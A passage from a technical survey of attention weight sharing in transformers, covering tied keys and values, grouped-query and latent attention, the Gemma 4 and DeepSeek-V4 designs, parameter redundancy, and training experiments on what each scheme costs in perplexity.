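$$q_i = E c_i, \qquad k_j = E p_j, \qquad v_j = E c_j ,$$

and an output matrix $D$ that converts the copied code into a prediction. A tied head of width $2r$ can do exactly the same by carrying both codes side by side:

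$$u_j = \begin{pmatrix} E p_j\\ E c_j\end{pmatrix}, \qquad q_i = \begin{pmatrix} E c_i\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & D\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros in the query remove the current-token half from the score, and the zeros in $W_O$ keep the previous-token half out of the output. The table shows what this requires for $r = 64$.

| Head | Weights | Numbers cached per token | Room for the two codes |
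|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, width 64 | 262,144 | 128 | 64 each |
| Tied, width 128 | 393,216, of which 131,072 are zero | 128 | 64 each |
| Tied, width 64 | 196,608 | 64 | 32 each, or both overlaid in 64 |

At width 128, $W_S$ is the old key matrix stacked on the old value matrix. The head has as many nonzero weights as the untied one and caches as many numbers, so sharing saves nothing for this head. The head still separates where to look from what to copy, but the separation is now in $W_Q$ and $W_O$ instead of $W_K$ and $W_V$.

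This affects the tools researchers use to find circuits. In a tied head, the key and value matrices read the same directions, so Yamagiwa and colleagues' measure of how heads connect gives the same number for a link through the keys as for one through the values. The measure could still show that the previous-token head feeds the induction head, but an analyst would also have to look at $W_Q$ and $W_O$ to learn whether the record helps the induction head find "Potter" or becomes part of what it copies.

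If the width stays at 64, the two codes must share those dimensions. The crudest way to do this is to add them, $u_j = E p_j + E c_j$, with the same code for both roles. In the text A B … A, with one-hot codes, the query for A then scores 1 at the first A, at B and at the final A. Because the scores are equal, each position gets a third of the attention, however sharp the softmax. In the resulting average, A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of one third, so the head promotes A ("Harry") three times as strongly as B ("Potter").

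Using different codes for the two roles avoids this but adds noise. If the codes are random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions, the dot product of two codes has a typical size of about 0.125, which is the chance score of a wrong position in an untied head. A tied head adds a second chance term from the current-token code, which raises the typical error to 0.177. Giving each code its own 32 dimensions produces the same error. In a text of a thousand tokens, the highest-scoring wrong position would score about 0.4 in the untied head and about 0.55 in either tied one, compared with 1 for the right position. With random codes, a tied head of width 64 is therefore roughly as noisy on this task as an untied head of width 32, though training can find better codes.

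Trained models do put both kinds of content at one position. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) examined transformers that had learned to recall the partner of an item from a list of pairs. Three models with ordinary softmax attention learned a circuit like the induction circuit, in which the first layer copies each pair's first item to the position of the second. With 4,096 pairs, one model put nearly all of the relevant first-layer attention on the right item, but the other two put only 51% and 59% there. In this circuit, the second item's position has to contain the first item for the match and the second for the answer, which a shared key-value matrix makes harder.

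### Several query heads reading through one KV head

Grouped-query attention (GQA) keeps keys and values separate but makes several heads use the same ones. For a query head $h$ in group $g$,

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^g .$$

Each head has its own query and output matrices, so four heads in a group can attend to different places and write different things. But they can match only on the 64 directions that $W_K^g$ keeps, whereas four untied heads could match on up to 256, and they can copy only from the 64 that $W_V^g$ keeps. If one head in the group does induction and another attends to earlier copies of the current token, the shared key must encode both the previous token and the token at its own position, though each head needs only one of these. In multi-query attention (MQA), all 16 heads share the same keys and values, so this constraint applies across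 all of them.

K=V therefore uses one vector for both matching and copying in a single head, while GQA uses one vector for matching in several heads and another for copying in those heads. With MQA and K=V together, everything a layer reads from an earlier position is contained in 64 numbers.

### Many heads reading from one compressed vector

Multi-head latent attention computes a compressed vector $c_j^{\text{lat}} = W_C x_j$ and expands it into separate keys and values for each head. Leaving positions aside, the circuits are

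$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top U_K^h W_C, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h U_V^h W_C .$$

Every circuit in the layer reads the stream through $W_C$, so with a latent vector of 256 numbers, the 16 heads together can read at most 256 of the stream's 1,024 directions. Within those, each head can use 64 for matching and a different 64 for copying. An induction head can still work, provided that the latent vector holds both the record it matches and the record it copies.

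The brackets can also go elsewhere. Multiplying $U_K^h$ into the query matrix and $U_V^h$ into the output matrix gives

$$s_{ij}^h \propto \big((U_K^h)^\top W_Q^h x_i\big)^\top c_j^{\text{lat}}, \qquad \text{output} = (W_O^h U_V^h)\sum_j A_{ij}^h\, c_j^{\text{lat}} .$$

The latent vector itself is now both the key and the value for every head. Latent attention is therefore MQA with K=V and a very wide shared vector, from which each head's query and output matrices select the parts that head needs. This is the same construction as the width-128 induction head, extended to a whole layer. DeepSeek's software uses this rearrangement when generating text. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) explains that the software reads the key and value from a single cached row. RoPE's rotation would come between $W_Q^h$ and $U_K^h$ and interfere with the rearrangement, so DeepSeek's design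 caches a small separate key for positional information.

The table sets the schemes side by side for the example layer, again leaving out RoPE.

| Scheme | Directions one head can match on | Directions one head can copy from | Directions the whole layer can read | A change to the shared matrix alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 64 | another 64 | 1,024 | nothing is shared |
| K=V | 64 | the same 64 | 1,024 | matching and copying in one head |
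| GQA, 4 KV heads | 64, the same for 4 heads | another 64, the same for 4 heads | 256 for keys, 256 for values | matching (or copying) in 4 heads |
| MQA | 64, the same for 16 heads | another 64, the same for 16 heads | 64 for keys, 64 for values | matching (or copying) in 16 heads |
| MQA with K=V | 64, the same for 16 heads | the same 64 | 64 | everything in the layer |
| Latent vector of 256 | any 64 within the 256 | any 64 within the 256 | 256 | everything in the layer |

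Latent attention has the same last entry as MQA with K=V, but it also has matrices specific to each head, so changing $U_K^h$ alters matching only in head $h$.

### Gemma 4: values taken from the keys in the global layers

Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 4 models have local attention layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole text. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the global layers reuse keys as values in every model except the two smallest, E2B and E4B, which save memory by letting later layers reuse cached keys and values instead. The report credits the idea to Kayyam and colleagues.

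Keys and values differ by the time the model uses them, even though the report's formula is "values = keys". Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.attentions*, part of its library for training language models, creates no value matrix when sharing is switched on. It multiplies the stream by the key matrix and uses the result as both key and value, then normalises each and applies RoPE to the key. Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4* switches sharing on only in global layers, which are every sixth layer, or 10 of the 60 layers in the 31-billion-parameter model and 5 of the 30 in the 26-billion one.

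Bainsla writes the result as two equations. With $y = W_K x$,

$$v = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(y), \qquad k = \mathrm{RoPE}(w \odot v).$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. All the KV heads in a layer share $w$, a list of 512 learned multipliers, one for each coordinate. RoPE rotates only 128 of the 512 coordinates. On the other 384, the key is the value with each coordinate rescaled.

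The multipliers can also separate the two roles. If training makes $w$ close to zero in some coordinate, that coordinate drops out of the matching but stays in the value. Anyone with the weights could check for this by reading 512 numbers per layer, but the query side has its own multipliers, and on the unrotated coordinates only the product of the two multipliers affects the matching.

In the 31-billion-parameter model, a global layer has 4 KV heads of width 512, each serving 8 query heads, and a local layer has 16 KV heads of width 256. The global heads are twice as wide, exactly the width a tied head needs to hold a 256-number key and a 256-number value side by side. The report doesn't give this as the reason for the width, and training may have divided the space differently.

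The published saving depends on the width of the untied head used for comparison. The report says that the design reduces the global cache by up to 37.5%. Bainsla derives this figure from 512 values plus 128 rotated key coordinates, or 640 numbers per KV head, compared with 1,024 for an untied head of the same width, 512. An untied head of width 256 would cache only 512 numbers. So if the tied head needs the extra 256 dimensions only to make up for the tie, tying saves no memory.

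Sharing keys and values also saves few weights, because the 32 query heads make the query and output matrices much larger than the key and value matrices. Dropping $W_V$ removes only 5.6% of the layer's attention weights. The tied layer still has nearly twice as many attention weights as an untied layer of width 256 with the same number of heads. Almost all of the tied layer's weights are in $W_Q$ and $W_O$, and any difference between what a head matches on and what it copies must now come from those two matrices.

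The open serving engines that Bainsla checked still store full keys and values. Bainsla built a prototype that stores only the 640 numbers. Mathematically, these determine the full key and value exactly, but with 16-bit numbers the rounding differs, and the prototype's generated text differed from the standard engine's on 88 of 432 test questions. The final answer changed on only two, which is within the standard engine's own variation from run to run. Rotating the keys at every read could reduce storage to 512 numbers, but would require new low-level code.

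### DeepSeek-V4: one entry for both roles, with the rotation undone

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention layers in which one vector serves as both key and value for all the query heads, which is MQA with K=V. NVIDIA's documentation for *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.layers*, which follows DeepSeek's official code, lists a single matrix that produces this vector.

Gemma takes the value before the rotation. DeepSeek-V4 applies RoPE to the last 64 coordinates of the shared vector, so the values are rotated too. The vLLM team, who make software for running language models, explain why this needs a correction. The head collects $\sum_j A_{ij} R_j u_j$, in which each $R_j$ depends on absolute position. The same phrase would produce a different output if it came later in the text. DeepSeek-V4 therefore rotates the result back by the position of the query:

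$$R_{-i} \sum_j A_{ij} R_j u_j = \sum_j A_{ij} R_{j-i}\, u_j .$$

The output depends only on the distances between tokens, so shifting the whole passage doesn't change it. But on the rotated coordinates, the OV circuit is now $W_O R_{j-i} W_S$, which differs for each distance. RoPE already made the QK circuit depend on distance in this way. In an ordinary model, an analyst can still compute one OV table per head and read off what the head copies from any position. In DeepSeek-V4, part of that table depends on how far away the copied token is. Gemma avoids this by storing 128 coordinates twice.

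Most entries in DeepSeek-V4's cache also represent more than one token. Some layers combine the vectors of 8 neighbouring tokens into one entry, starting a new entry every 4 tokens, while others combine 128. According to the vLLM team, sharing keys and values reduces memory use by a factor of two, and this compression reduces it by a factor of between 4 and 128. A head that attends to a compressed entry attends to a short passage, so explaining what it copies requires including the learned weights that blended the passage. A separate window of recent tokens stays uncompressed.

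In the layers with lighter compression, part of the matching does not use the shared vector. A component called the lightning indexer first scores all the compressed entries using a separate set of compressed keys, and the main attention uses only the highest-scoring entries. Because these extra keys don't also serve as values, the model can use them to separate where to look from what to copy, at least in the first rough selection. An analyst who studied only the main attention would miss this, since an entry that the indexer rejects gets no attention, whatever its key.

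### What the two reports leave unmeasured

Neither the Gemma report's account of the architecture and benchmarks nor DeepSeek's description of its attention design compares a model with K=V to the same model without it, and both developers changed many things at once. On MRCR, a test of retrieval with eight hidden items in texts of 128,000 tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.4% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 13.5%. But Gemma 4 also reasons in writing before it answers, which Gemma 3 didn't do.

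The score does rule out the most pessimistic reading of the algebra, since heads with tied keys and values evidently can retrieve. In Gemma 4's larger models, local layers attend to only 1,024 tokens, so any head that copies directly from further back is in a global layer, where keys and values are tied. These heads are 512 wide, however, so their success is weak evidence about a tied head of width 64. Measuring how much K=V itself hurts performance requires controlled training runs like those of Kayyam and colleagues.

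### Editing the weights of a tied head

Researchers sometimes change a weight matrix to test what it does, and developers change weights when they fine-tune a model. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta$ to the shared matrix. The circuits change by

$$W_Q^\top \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_O \Delta .$$

If $W_Q$ and $W_O$ have full rank, both expressions are nonzero whenever $\Delta$ is nonzero, so every edit to the keys also changes the values. Likewise, in GQA, any change to $W_K^g$ alters the QK circuit of every query head in the group.

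An edit to $u_j$ can change the values without changing the attention scores only if it acts along directions in which the queries are zero. The width-128 induction head has such directions because its query is zero on the current-token half. Changing the rows of $W_S$ that produce this half changes what the head copies but not its attention pattern. A trained head may have an approximate version of this split, which one can look for by finding directions in which $W_Q$ is small and $W_O$ is large. In a Gemma global layer, the queries of all 8 heads that share the KV head would have to be near zero along the same direction.

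Editing $W_Q$ changes only where the head attends, and editing $W_O$ changes only what it writes, but neither edit can make the head respond to a source-token feature that $W_S$ discards. Adding that feature to the keys means changing $W_S$, which adds it to the values too. If the tied head has no spare directions, $W_O$ can block the new content only by also blocking something the head used to copy.

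In Gemma's code, the global layers have no value matrix and use the key matrix to compute values, which complicates fine-tuning. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices attached to chosen weight matrices while the rest of the model stays frozen. If they adapt the query and key matrices to change only where the model attends, they also change the values in every global layer. Adapting the value matrices has no direct effect on those layers. Comparing the two choices would therefore not cleanly separate matching from copying. The confusion would be worst for long texts, since only the global layers attend to all of a long text at once.

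RMSNorm can also spread an edit's effect to parts of $y$ that the edit didn't touch. If an edit adds to $y$ a perpendicular vector of equal length, RMSNorm shrinks the original vector to 71% of its former size in both the key and the value. Multiplying the whole key matrix of one KV head by a positive constant, however, has practically no effect, because RMSNorm divides the constant out.

There are two ways to change Gemma's keys alone for all the query heads that share them. The first is to edit $w$, which acts on the keys but not the values. This can only rescale coordinates, and it does so for all four KV heads in the layer. The second is to replace the keys while the model runs, because key and value are separate arrays once the code has copied the projection. This works with the standard cache, which stores both in full. In Bainsla's compact cache, 384 of the 640 numbers belong to both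 the key and the value, so overwriting a stored key would also overwrite most of the value.

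## Which attention weights are redundant, and where removed weights go

Because of their gauge freedom, attention heads have some redundant weights, and single entries of their matrices have no fixed meaning. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use the term identifiability for the extent to which a network's function determines its parameters, and note that it matters for interpreting and comparing trained networks. Attention heads are not fully identifiable, since for any invertible 64-by-64 matrices $M$ and $N$, the changes

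$$W_Q \to M W_Q,\quad W_K \to (M^{-1})^\top W_K \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_V \to N W_V,\quad W_O \to W_O N^{-1}$$

have no effect. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, give the conditions under which an ordinary layer has no other redundancy except the order of its heads: all its matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK product. Almost all weights meet them.

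### How each constraint shrinks the freedom

In GQA, all the query heads in a group use one key matrix, so they must use the same $M$. They must share $N$ for the same reason. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that for almost all weights, these are the only gradual changes that have no effect.

With K=V, one matrix $W_S$ belongs to both circuits, so a single transformation has to act on three matrices at once:

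$$W_S \to N W_S,\qquad W_Q \to (N^{-1})^\top W_Q,\qquad W_O \to W_O N^{-1}.$$

With Q=K, the attention score depends on $W^\top W$. Replacing $W$ with $MW$ preserves this only if $M^\top M = I$, so $M$ must be a rotation or a reflection. For a head dimension of 64, such a matrix has 2,016 free parameters, compared with 4,096 for an arbitrary invertible matrix.

In the cyclic ring of Sidharth SS, each head takes its keys from the next head's matrix, so the choice of $M_h$ for one head determines the choice for all the others. If head $h$ uses $M_h$, the next head must use $(M_h^{-1})^\top$, the one after that $M_h$ again, and so on. With an even number of heads, the whole ring has one free matrix.

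With RoPE, $M$ must also leave the rotations between queries and keys unchanged:

$$M^\top R_\Delta = R_\Delta M^\top \quad\text{for every distance } \Delta .$$

RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed, so the only matrices that pass this test are those that rotate and rescale each pair separately. Specifying such a matrix takes two numbers per pair, or 64 per head. Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE doesn't affect the freedom between values and outputs. But with K=V, the same matrix acts on keys and values, so RoPE restricts the values as well.

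RoPE also gives the query and key coordinates some fixed meaning. The fastest-rotating pair of coordinates stays separate from the other pairs in every equivalent copy of the model, so an analyst can ask what that pair matches on. A single coordinate within the pair still has no fixed meaning.

The table shows the number of independent directions in which the weights of the example layer (width 1,024, 16 heads) can change without any effect. Percentages are relative to the layer's total number of attention weights.

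| Scheme | What remains free | Redundant weights, no RoPE | Redundant weights, RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | $M$ and $N$ for each head | 131,072 (3.1%) | 66,560 (1.6%) |
| GQA, 4 KV heads | $M$ and $N$ for each group | 32,768 (1.3%) | 16,640 (0.6%) |
| MQA | one $M$ and one $N$ | 8,192 (0.4%) | 4,160 (0.2%) |
| K=V | $N$ for each head | 65,536 (2.1%) | 1,024 (0.03%) |
| Q=K | a rotation or reflection, and $N$, for each head | 97,792 (3.1%) | 66,048 (2.1%) |
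| Cyclic ring | one $M$, and $N$ for each head | 69,632 (2.2%) | 65,600 (2.1%) |

Reduced redundancy accounts for only a small fraction of the weights that sharing removes. K=V, for example, removes 1,048,576 weights from the layer but lowers the redundancy by 65,536, so about 94% of the removed weights could have affected the function. The figure is 97% for Q=K without RoPE and at least 93% for every scheme in the table.

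### The numbers for Llama-2-70B

The redundant share is even smaller in production models because they are wider and have more heads. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that with $H$ heads of the usual width, a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the query and key weights is redundant. With one full-width head, half would be redundant. Dividing attention into many heads had therefore removed most of the redundancy before anyone shared keys or values.

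Morrow's example is Meta's Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads of width 128 and 8 KV heads. If every query head had its own key matrix, a layer would have $64 \times 128^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ redundant query and key weights. With 8 groups it has $8 \times 128^2 = 131{,}072$. These numbers sound large, but the layer has tens of millions of query and key weights:

| Design | Query and key weights per layer | Redundant, no RoPE | Redundant, RoPE |
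|---|---|---|---|
| 64 key heads | 134,217,728 | 1,048,576 (0.78%) | 8,192 (0.006%) |
| 8 key heads | 75,497,472 | 131,072 (0.17%) | 1,024 (0.001%) |

Morrow's text doesn't quite match the last column. It gives the redundancy of a layer with both RoPE and GQA as $GD$, the number of groups times the head width, which is 1,024 here. But its example uses 131,072, which is $GD^2$, the count for GQA alone. Llama 2 uses RoPE, so 1,024 is the right figure for its queries and keys. The values and outputs still have a separate redundancy of 131,072.

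Either way, an analyst who removed all the redundancy would still have to explain more than 99.8% of the query and key weights. GQA removes 58.7 million of these weights per layer, and even without RoPE, only 1.6% of the removed weights were redundant.

RoPE leaves too few rotations between queries and keys to help with compression, so *GaugeQuant* (2026) ignores them. It uses the rotations available between values and outputs to look for an equivalent copy of a model that degrades less when its numbers are rounded to a few bits.

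Morrow also shows that a key bias, a constant vector added to every key, has no effect. It changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. This holds only without RoPE, because the rotation makes the change depend on the distance between the tokens.

### A small redundancy can still mislead

Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing its $W_K$ by $c$ doesn't change the model's predictions, with or without RoPE. But it divides the gradient for $W_Q$ by $c$ and multiplies the gradient for $W_K$ by $c$. (A gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as the weights change.) Developers sometimes use gradient size to decide which heads matter and which to remove.

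Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled trained models in this way and ranked their heads again. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after was one in three. In one classifier, the two rankings differed on 4 of the 22 heads to remove, and the pruned models scored 50.92% and 94.84%. Kim also proves that suitable rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, provided their gradients are not zero. The public models in the study were already fairly balanced, needing factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 to equalise the paired matrices. The worst cases may therefore be rare in models that nobody has rescaled, though some compression tools do rescale weights.

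Ablating a head's output avoids this problem, because the output is the same in every equivalent copy. Working with the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ avoids it too. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses these products to characterise heads by quantities that don't depend on the choice of basis. Tying queries to keys also solves the problem for the query and key matrices, since $c$ can then only be 1 or −1, so the gradient for the shared matrix has the same size in every copy. K=V leaves one free scale per head, and GQA leaves one per group on the query-key side.

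Training can move weights along redundant directions too. Morrow trained a small model on Shakespeare's text and found that plain gradient descent largely avoided these directions, while AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, did not. In another run, Morrow replaced the query and key weights every 200 steps with an equivalent copy in which the two matrices were balanced. This made no difference to the overall loss. Someone comparing two checkpoints entry by entry could therefore see changes in the weights that have no effect on the model.

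### Replacing the query matrix by the identity

Many more weights are redundant if the residual stream's basis can also change. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains that this basis must be the same in every layer, whereas the bases inside the heads can differ from layer to layer. In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, the revised version of *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) remove an entire weight matrix by changing the stream's basis.

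Stack the query matrices of all 16 heads in one layer into a single 1,024-by-1,024 matrix $T$, and suppose that $T$ is invertible. Now let the stream carry $\tilde x_i = T x_i$ instead of $x_i$. The queries are then already in the stream, so the first head can take the first 64 coordinates as its query, the second head the next 64, and so on. The layer's query matrix has become the identity. The other matrices have to adapt:

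| Matrix | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | $T W_E$ and $T W_P$ |
| Keys and values, every layer | $W_K T^{-1}$ and $W_V T^{-1}$ |
| Queries, every other layer | $W_Q T^{-1}$ |
| Attention output, every layer | $T W_O$ |
| MLP input and output, every layer | $W_{\text{in}} T^{-1}$ and $T W_{\text{out}}$ |
| Unembedding | $W_U T^{-1}$ |

Every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes $T$, and every matrix that writes to it applies $T$. For instance, the keys are $W_K T^{-1} T x_j = W_K x_j$, the same as before. Karbevski and Mijoski prove the result one layer at a time, showing that if the stream entering a layer is $T$ times the original, so is the stream leaving it. After the last layer, the new unembedding cancels $T$, so the predictions are identical. RoPE doesn't affect this result, because the queries and keys it rotates haven't changed.

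In multi-head attention, $T$ could equally be the stacked key matrix or the stacked value matrix. In GQA, $T$ can only be the query matrix. In Llama-2-70B, for example, the stacked key matrix maps 8,192 numbers to 1,024, so it has no inverse.

The layer has a quarter fewer attention weights, but the complexity has moved elsewhere, because $T$ is now a factor in the neighbouring weights. The QK table of Elhage and colleagues, which gives the attention between each pair of tokens in a one-layer model, stays exactly the same because the $T$ in the new embeddings cancels the $T^{-1}$ in the new keys. However, the embeddings and all earlier layers now determine each head's query directly. For example, coordinates 129 to 192 of the stream are now the third head's query, so the embeddings and earlier layers must write that query into those coordinates.

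### The conditions

In an ordinary model, the exact result covers only one layer. $T$ has 1,048,576 entries, as many as one layer's query matrices, and choosing it fixes the stream's basis. The 20-layer example model has 80 attention matrices, counting each layer's heads together, and the theorem removes one of them. The 25% figure in the paper's abstract applies to a layer whose query matrix has been removed.

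The skip connection makes it hard to remove more weights. It carries the old stream past a block so that the model can add the block's result to it. Suppose the next layer uses the basis $T_2$ instead of $T_1$. The skip connection around the MLP delivers $T_1 x$, so the MLP would have to add $(T_2 - T_1)x$ to its normal output. Karbevski and Mijoski study this for MLPs that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Even to absorb an extra $x$, an MLP of the same width needs a set of hidden units whose output and input weights multiply to exactly $-I$, which random weights almost never satisfy. In tests on synthetic data, however, MLPs with a smoother activation function learned to approximate a similar correction with an error of 4 to 6%, compared with 11 to 14% for the best purely linear fit.

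This limit does not apply to two kinds of model. If the MLP has no skip connection, its output matrix can convert from one layer's basis to the next layer's. If all layers have the same weights, the same $T$ works for every layer. In both cases, every query matrix can become the identity.

Normalisation is another obstacle to removing the query matrix. Real models rescale the stream according to its length before each read, and a matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes that length unevenly. With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, *Transformer models are gauge invariant* permits only rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged. A trained query matrix is not normally such a rotation. Karbevski and Mijoski conclude that the query matrix can't be removed exactly using standard components while LayerNorm is present. They point to earlier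 work that removed LayerNorm from trained models with little loss, after which the theorem would apply to one layer.

Tied embeddings also make it harder to remove weights. The new embedding $TW_E$ and unembedding $W_E^\top T^{-1}$ are transposes of each other only if $T$ is a rotation or reflection. For any other $T$, a model with ordinary skip connections needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices. In the example model, separating them would add 51.5 million weights in order to remove one million.

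### Training without query matrices

Karbevski and Mijoski also trained small GPT-style models from scratch with the identity matrix in place of the query matrix in all 12 layers. These models had LayerNorm, both kinds of skip connection and tied embeddings, so the exact theorem did not cover them. The researchers trained all the models on the same 29.5 billion tokens in the same order.

| Model | Weights excluding embeddings | Peak learning rate | Validation loss |
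|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95M | 0.0006 | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLP | 77.88M | 0.0006 | 2.955 |
| Standard, narrower stream | 79.73M | 0.0006 | 2.956 |
| No query matrices | 77.88M | 0.0016 | 2.944 |
| No query matrices, larger MLP | 84.95M | 0.0022 | 2.929 |

The model without query matrices matched the standard one with 8% fewer weights, and did better when the saved weights went into the MLP. Karbevski and Mijoski conclude that the query weights contribute nothing to generalisation, which is a stronger claim than their runs support. The reduced models had a higher peak learning rate, a deeper decay and halved attention scores, while the standard models kept the usual GPT settings. The differences in loss are about half a percent or less, and Karbevski and Mijoski leave repeat runs with other random seeds to future work. A standard model whose learning rate was tuned as carefully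 might outperform the reduced ones.

The runs show that a small language model can learn well without query matrices, but not which parts of the model take over their role. The theorem gives a formula for this, but it applies to converting an existing model under the theorem's assumptions, and these models were trained from scratch.

### How tying differs

Tying Q=K removes as many weights from a layer as setting one matrix to the identity, but it has a different effect. Sidharth SS illustrates tying with two numbers $a$ and $b$ that affect a model only through their product. Setting $a = b$ makes the product $a^2$, which can never be negative. Setting $a = 1$ loses nothing, because the product is then $b$, which can take any value.

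Karbevski and Mijoski's theorem is the matrix version of setting $a = 1$. Where its conditions hold, the model can still compute every function it could before. Q=K is the matrix version of setting $a = b$, and it limits a head to symmetric scores that are never negative on the diagonal. K=V limits a head to pairs of circuits that read the same 64 directions. No change of basis elsewhere in the model can restore the circuits a tied head has lost.

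With LayerNorm and all their skip connections in place, the trained models without query matrices can also compute fewer functions than the standard model.

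## Training experiments on what sharing costs in capability

The algebra shows which functions a tied head can't compute, but language modeling may not require those functions. Researchers test whether it does by training models that differ only in how they share attention weights, then comparing how well the models predict text.

Kayyam and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They trained GPT-style models of about 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. Models of the same size differed only in their attention projections. The GQA models in the table keep a quarter of the KV heads.

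| Design | Perplexity, 300M | Change | Perplexity, 1.2B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 5.11 | | 5.004 | |
| K=V | 5.27 | +3.1% | 5.128 | +2.48% |
| Q=K | 5.36 | +4.9% | not trained | |
| Q=K=V | 6.41 | +25.4% | not trained | |
| GQA | 5.15 | +0.7% | 5.030 | +0.52% |
| MQA | 5.19 | +1.5% | 5.057 | +1.06% |
| GQA with K=V | 5.32 | +3.9% | 5.158 | +3.08% |
| MQA with K=V | 5.36 | +4.8% | 5.212 | +4.16% |

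Sharing KV heads reduces capability slightly, tying keys to values reduces it more, and only tying queries, keys and values together does serious damage, far more than the two single ties combined. The algebra suggests this is because a head with Q=K=V attends to positions whose vectors resemble the current one and copies those same vectors, so it mostly retrieves information it already has. A separate value matrix lets a matching position supply new information.

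The smaller differences are less certain than they look in the table, because Kayyam and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds for the language models. At 300M, the K=V, GQA and MQA models also finished with a slightly lower training loss than MHA (1.72 against 1.73), the opposite of the validation order. Overfitting probably doesn't explain this, because training covered only a small part of SlimPajama.

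A second evaluation of the 1.2B models, on texts cut to fixed lengths, changed some of the results. MQA now beat MHA by 1.1% to 2.8%, and GQA with K=V beat K=V alone, the reverse of their order in the table. Kayyam and colleagues attribute the MQA result to how they cut the texts. That may be right, but it means a gap of 1% or 2% can depend on the choice of test.

Model size also made surprisingly little difference. Quadrupling the parameters lowered MHA's perplexity by only 2%, and the 1.2B model with K=V has slightly higher perplexity than the 300M model without it. The peak learning rate was 0.00006, a tenth of what Karbevski and Mijoski used for their standard model, so the larger models may have been far from fully trained. Kayyam and colleagues suggest that bigger models tolerate K=V better, since the increase in perplexity it caused fell from 3.1% to 2.48%. But two model sizes are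 weak evidence for a trend, especially if the models were undertrained.

### Missing weights or the tie itself

K=V removes 6.9% of the 300M model's weights, and a smaller model would predict worse even without tying. Kayyam and colleagues didn't train an untied model of that size for comparison, but in Karbevski and Mijoski's runs, a standard model with 8% fewer weights had 1.1% higher perplexity. By that rough measure, the smaller size accounts for about a third of the increase in perplexity from K=V.

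Kayyam and colleagues' figures allow a sharper test of whether the missing weights caused the loss. K=V removes fewer weights from a model with fewer KV heads, so if missing weights were the cause, K=V should cause almost no loss in an MQA model.

| K=V added to | Weights removed, 300M | Rise in perplexity | Weights removed, 1.2B | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 21.0M | 3.1% | 92.3M | 2.5% |
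| GQA | 5.2M | 3.3% | 23.1M | 2.5% |
| MQA | 1.3M | 3.3% | 2.9M | 3.1% |

Perplexity rises by about 3% whether the tie removes 92 million weights or 1.3 million, so most of the increase must come from the tie itself rather than from the loss of weights. However, adding K=V to GQA in the second evaluation raised perplexity by only 0.2% to 0.4%, which is evidence against this explanation.

A tie can hurt in two ways: the model may be unable to represent a good solution, or it may be slower to find one. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Keyless Attention*, tested a design that helps to tell these apart, although they present it differently. They drop the key matrix, match queries against the values, and put an extra learned matrix $W_R$ on the query side:

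$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_R W_Q x_i)^\top (W_V x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

After training, $W_R$ and $W_Q$ are multiplied into a single query matrix, which leaves an ordinary K=V head. The extra matrix therefore doesn't let the head compute anything new, and can only change how training proceeds.

In 12-layer models, plain K=V ended with a higher validation loss than standard attention, but adding $W_R$ appeared to bring the loss roughly level with standard attention (3.522 against 3.518, averaged over three seeds). Gao and Xu conclude that the key's routing role needs a replacement. Since both K=V versions can represent the same functions, a better reading is that optimisation accounts for part of plain K=V's higher loss.

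These models, however, trained for ten epochs on 30 million tokens and soon began to overfit, which is when a constraint can help. With $W_R$, the K=V design beat standard attention at its best checkpoint in four of five models, and its loss rose more slowly afterwards. The advantage disappeared on fresh data. When Gao and Xu trained 3-billion-parameter models on a single pass through about a billion tokens, perplexity was 3.9% higher with their design (25.80 against 24.83). They attribute this gap to slower convergence, but a model that size has barely started to learn after a billion tokens, so the run can't show whether the design only slows learning or also limits what the model can learn. This result is the more relevant of the two because production models train mostly on text they haven't seen before. It is also close to what Kayyam and colleagues found.

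In *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) tied keys and values only partly. In their grouped-tied attention, half of each key comes from the value vector. The other half carries RoPE and comes from a separate projection that all the KV heads in the layer share. At 1.47 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, the design reached a perplexity of 10.129, compared with 10.202 for GQA with the same number of KV heads, and cached 44% less. Rotating the tied half made the model worse, even when they undid the rotation before using that half as part of the value. A head with this design can match on information that isn't in its value, which isn't possible with plain K=V. They didn't train a fully tied model for comparison, so they didn't measure how much the untied half helps.

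### What goes wrong when queries equal keys

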